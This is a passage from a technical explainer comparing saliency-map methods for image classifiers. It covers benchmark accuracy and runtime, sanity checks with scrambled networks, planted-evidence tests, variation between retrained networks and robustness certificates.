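The computation needed to make the maps differs most on microscope slides of lymph nodes. The classifier divides a slide into patches of 224 by 224 pixels, turns each patch into a list of numbers and combines the lists into one tumour score. Danese and colleagues tested whether each map ranked tumour patches above the healthy patches around them. A ranking score of 1 means every tumour patch ranked above all the healthy ones, and 0.5 is chance.

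| Method | Ranking of tumour patches | Time for one slide |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.994 | 5.8 s |
| Grad-CAM | 0.993 | 4.0 s |
| WaFR | 0.949 | 6.3 s |
| SmoothGrad | 0.943 | 741 s |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.778 | 80 s |
| LIME | 0.744 | 6,390 s |
| Partition SHAP | 0.736 | 2.4 s |
| Occlusion | 0.625 | 0.6 s |
| Random map | 0.509 | 0 s |
| Integrated gradients | 0.392 | 207 s |

Grad-CAM ranked the tumour better than WaFR on 42 of 45 slides, and removing its top-ranked patches also lowered the tumour probability faster. The plain gradient did just as well, despite its poor results on photographs. One likely reason is that the test compares whole patches, so the noise between single pixels averages out. Integrated gradients did worse than the random map, though it ran on only ten slides. Anyone with access to this classifier's gradients would have little reason to use a model-agnostic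 method on these slides.

Most of the gap between 6,390 seconds and 2.4 comes from the software, so the times are not a fair comparison of the methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP use about 1,000 passes each, yet LIME's time is 80 times as long. Danese and colleagues estimated LIME's figure from its first 120 passes. The figures for WaFR and Partition SHAP depend on stored patch descriptions, which let the network avoid reprocessing unchanged patches. In a second test, which left out Kernel SHAP, all the methods used the same stored descriptions, and LIME took about 1.8 seconds, Partition SHAP 2.0 and WaFR 1.1. Without stored descriptions, the typical times were 1.1 hours for LIME, 1.3 hours for Kernel SHAP, 53 minutes for Partition SHAP and 16 minutes for WaFR.

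### ShapBPT's experiments

Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT, the version of Partition SHAP whose regions follow colours, in seven experiments. Three used ImageNet photographs with a convolutional network and two vision transformers. The others covered object detection, facial features such as eyeglasses, defects in hazelnuts, and an artificial model. The researchers measured deletion, insertion and how much the map overlapped with the object's outline.

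On average across the experiments, ShapBPT led on these measures, and it beat most other methods with only 100 passes. On the ordinary ImageNet test with ResNet-50, however, Partition SHAP was slightly better on insertion, and Grad-CAM matched ShapBPT's overlap with the objects. LIME was at a disadvantage because Rashid and colleagues divided each picture into one region for every five passes, or 200 regions for 1,000 passes, while the LIME software's defaults give about 17 passes per region.

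The artificial model's output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible, so the object's outline is the right answer by construction. Rashid and colleagues call this experiment fully unbiased, and it does rule out the possibility that the model relied on pixels outside the object. But the model is linear, so apart from sampling error, the methods differ only in how well their regions follow the outline. The experiment therefore mainly tests segmentation, which is ShapBPT's strength. It can't show how well ShapBPT handles evidence outside the object, such as snow, or regions that matter only in combination.

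In a user study, 20 graduate students ranked four maps for each of four photographs by how well they helped them understand the prediction. This gave 80 rankings:

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Partition SHAP | 6% | 3.24 |

ShapBPT's lead over Partition SHAP was clear, but its leads over Grad-CAM and LIME were not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.079 and 0.092). The students said they liked its crisp maps, but they had no way to know which map was accurate, so the study measures clarity.

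Both teams tested their own method and found it the best or close to it. Danese and colleagues also tuned two of WaFR's settings on ResNet-50, using separate ImageNet photographs, but ran the rival methods at recommended settings. Their results for ShapBPT are more useful, because they had no stake in it. With a fifth as many passes as Partition SHAP, ShapBPT did better on the grids but worse on deletion, insertion and μFidelity. This is compatible with Rashid and colleagues' claim that regions based on colour save passes, but it doesn't show that such regions give better maps when passes are plentiful.

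### Scrambled networks

Before these comparisons, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed two tests of whether a map describes the network at all. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, and the second trains a network on shuffled labels. Either change should alter the map, because the network no longer uses the same evidence.

Many popular methods failed. Their maps barely depended on the higher layers or on the labels, so they mostly reflected the network's architecture, according to a 2023 summary by Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did best. Guided backpropagation failed, apparently because discarding negative signals is enough to stop the map from depending on what the network learned.

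A failure in this test is more informative than a pass. Random scores pass because they change completely whenever the weights do, yet they explain nothing. The result also depends on how the two maps are compared. On a handwritten digit with a black background, gradient times input scores every background pixel zero, whatever the weights are. The maps of a trained and a scrambled network can then look alike because both show the digit.

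### Planted evidence

Zhou, Booth and colleagues built a test with a known answer by changing the training data. They collected photographs of birds from easily confused pairs of species and gave each photograph a new label by coin toss. They then altered only the photographs with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or changing its brightness. Because the label no longer depended on the bird, a network could succeed only by using the alteration.

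Of the 100 networks trained, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%, compared with about 50% for guessing. With 200 test photographs, the chance of guessing at least 190 correctly is below 1 in 10⁴³, so these networks had learned the alteration.

The correct region includes every place where an alteration could appear, even in photographs without one. Suppose a watermark sits at the top of positive images and at the bottom of negative ones. A network may classify an image as negative because the top is empty, so a map that marks this empty space is correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out that earlier tests would have counted it as wrong. They also retrained a network on data from an earlier test in which the background always matched the label. The network could classify the pictures from either the animal alone or the background alone, so the region the test counted as correct was not the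 only one the network could use.

One test measured the share of the total score, ignoring signs, that the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP each placed in the correct region. The share should have been close to 100%, but no method reached that level consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture, where random scores would get 40%. At 69%, the average size of the scores outside the region was still about 30% of the average inside it.

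That result is worse for some uses than others. Someone looking at the SHAP map would often notice that the scores were concentrated in the right place, but couldn't conclude from a moderate score on a bird's wing that the network used the wing.

Danese and colleagues planted a small checkerboard pattern in artificial scenes and trained networks to detect it. They gave the other methods about as many passes as WaFR used. On images 8,192 pixels wide, WaFR's top pixel always hit the target, LIME's hit it about half the time, RISE's a quarter of the time and Kernel SHAP's almost never. With 50 regions per image, each region is far wider than the targets, which were at most 256 pixels wide, so even when the top region contains the target, a random pixel in that region will usually miss it.

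### Networks trained twice

Because training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, two runs on the same data produce different networks, often with similar accuracy. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 ResNet-18 networks on ten ImageNet classes. The networks' accuracy ranged from 87.4% to 89.1%, but their gradient maps of the same photograph could mark very different places. For a picture of a golf ball, one network's map had almost no overlap with the average map.

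To measure the variation, they calculated each pixel's average score μ and standard deviation σ over the networks, then divided the overall size of the first by that of the second:

signal-to-noise ratio = √(Σ μ_i²) / √(Σ σ_i²)

For gradients, the average ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59, depending on the network and the data, so the differences between runs were larger than what the runs had in common. If a pixel had a ratio of 0.59 and its scores followed a normal distribution, its score would have the opposite sign to its average in about 28% of the trained networks.

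The random starting weights were only part of the cause. When all the networks started from the same weights, the ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. Gradients tended to be noisier in deeper networks and less noisy in wider ones.

Woerl and colleagues found that retraining a network changed the maps from every method they tested, including SHAP, LIME, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Some were noisier than the plain gradient. Grad-CAM at the last layer was less affected. SmoothGrad removes visible specks from a map, but retraining the network can still change the cleaned map.

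Their remedy is to average the maps of many networks. The noise falls with the square root of the number of networks, so raising the ratio from 0.59 to 3 would take about 26 of them. Averaging suits a researcher who uses networks only as a tool to learn which features in tissue images go with a good prognosis, but not an auditor who has to explain the one network that a hospital uses. Two networks may rely on different pixels, as the impossibility theorem for correlated features assumes, and accurate maps of the two should then differ.

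### Small changes to the image

Woerl and colleagues also cite research in which tiny changes to an image were enough to produce almost any map. A one-pixel function shows how this can happen to a gradient:

f(x) = x + 0.001 × sin(1,000x)

If a model's output depends on one pixel as f(x) = x + sin(1,000x)/1,000, its slope is 1 + cos(1,000x). Moving the pixel by 0.003 can take the slope from 2 to almost 0, while the output changes by only about 0.003. Occlusion and integrated gradients with a black reference both score the pixel as f(x) − f(0), so their scores also change by only about 0.003. Comparing the image with a distant reference protects against this kind of ripple, though not against every deliberate attack.

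Changing how a computer stores images can also alter some maps without affecting the classifier's decisions. Suppose new software adds 10 to every pixel in the four-pixel dog picture, and an engineer lowers the classifier's constant by 49 to compensate. The dog score is still 437.9, and the scores for all other pictures stay the same too. The plain gradient doesn't change either, but gradient times input for the first three pixels changes from 84, 300.3 and 50.4 to 99, 313.3 and 71.4.

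The scores from integrated gradients, occlusion, SHAP and LIME depend on whether the reference or fill shifts with the picture. They stay the same if the black reference also moves from 0 to 10, but if it stays at 0, they change just as gradient times input scores do. LIME's default fill, the mean colour of each region, shifts with the picture automatically.

Pixel-level certificates, a development from 2025, give a guarantee against small changes. They use randomized smoothing, which replaces one map with a vote. The software makes maps of many noisy copies of the image and marks the top-scoring pixels in each. A pixel counts as important in the final map if most copies mark it. When a share p of the copies agree, that pixel's status can't change as long as the alteration to the image is smaller than

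r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 90% agreement, r is 0.32, which covers a change of 82 brightness levels in a single colour value. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, r covers only about a fifth of a level in each. Because the software can test only a sample of copies, it uses a cautious estimate of p, and the guarantee holds with high probability.

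The certificate applies to the map produced by the vote, which may differ from the original map. It covers only whether a pixel is marked, not the pixel's exact score or whether the network used it. The centre map does not depend on the picture, so all its pixels would get the strongest certificate available.
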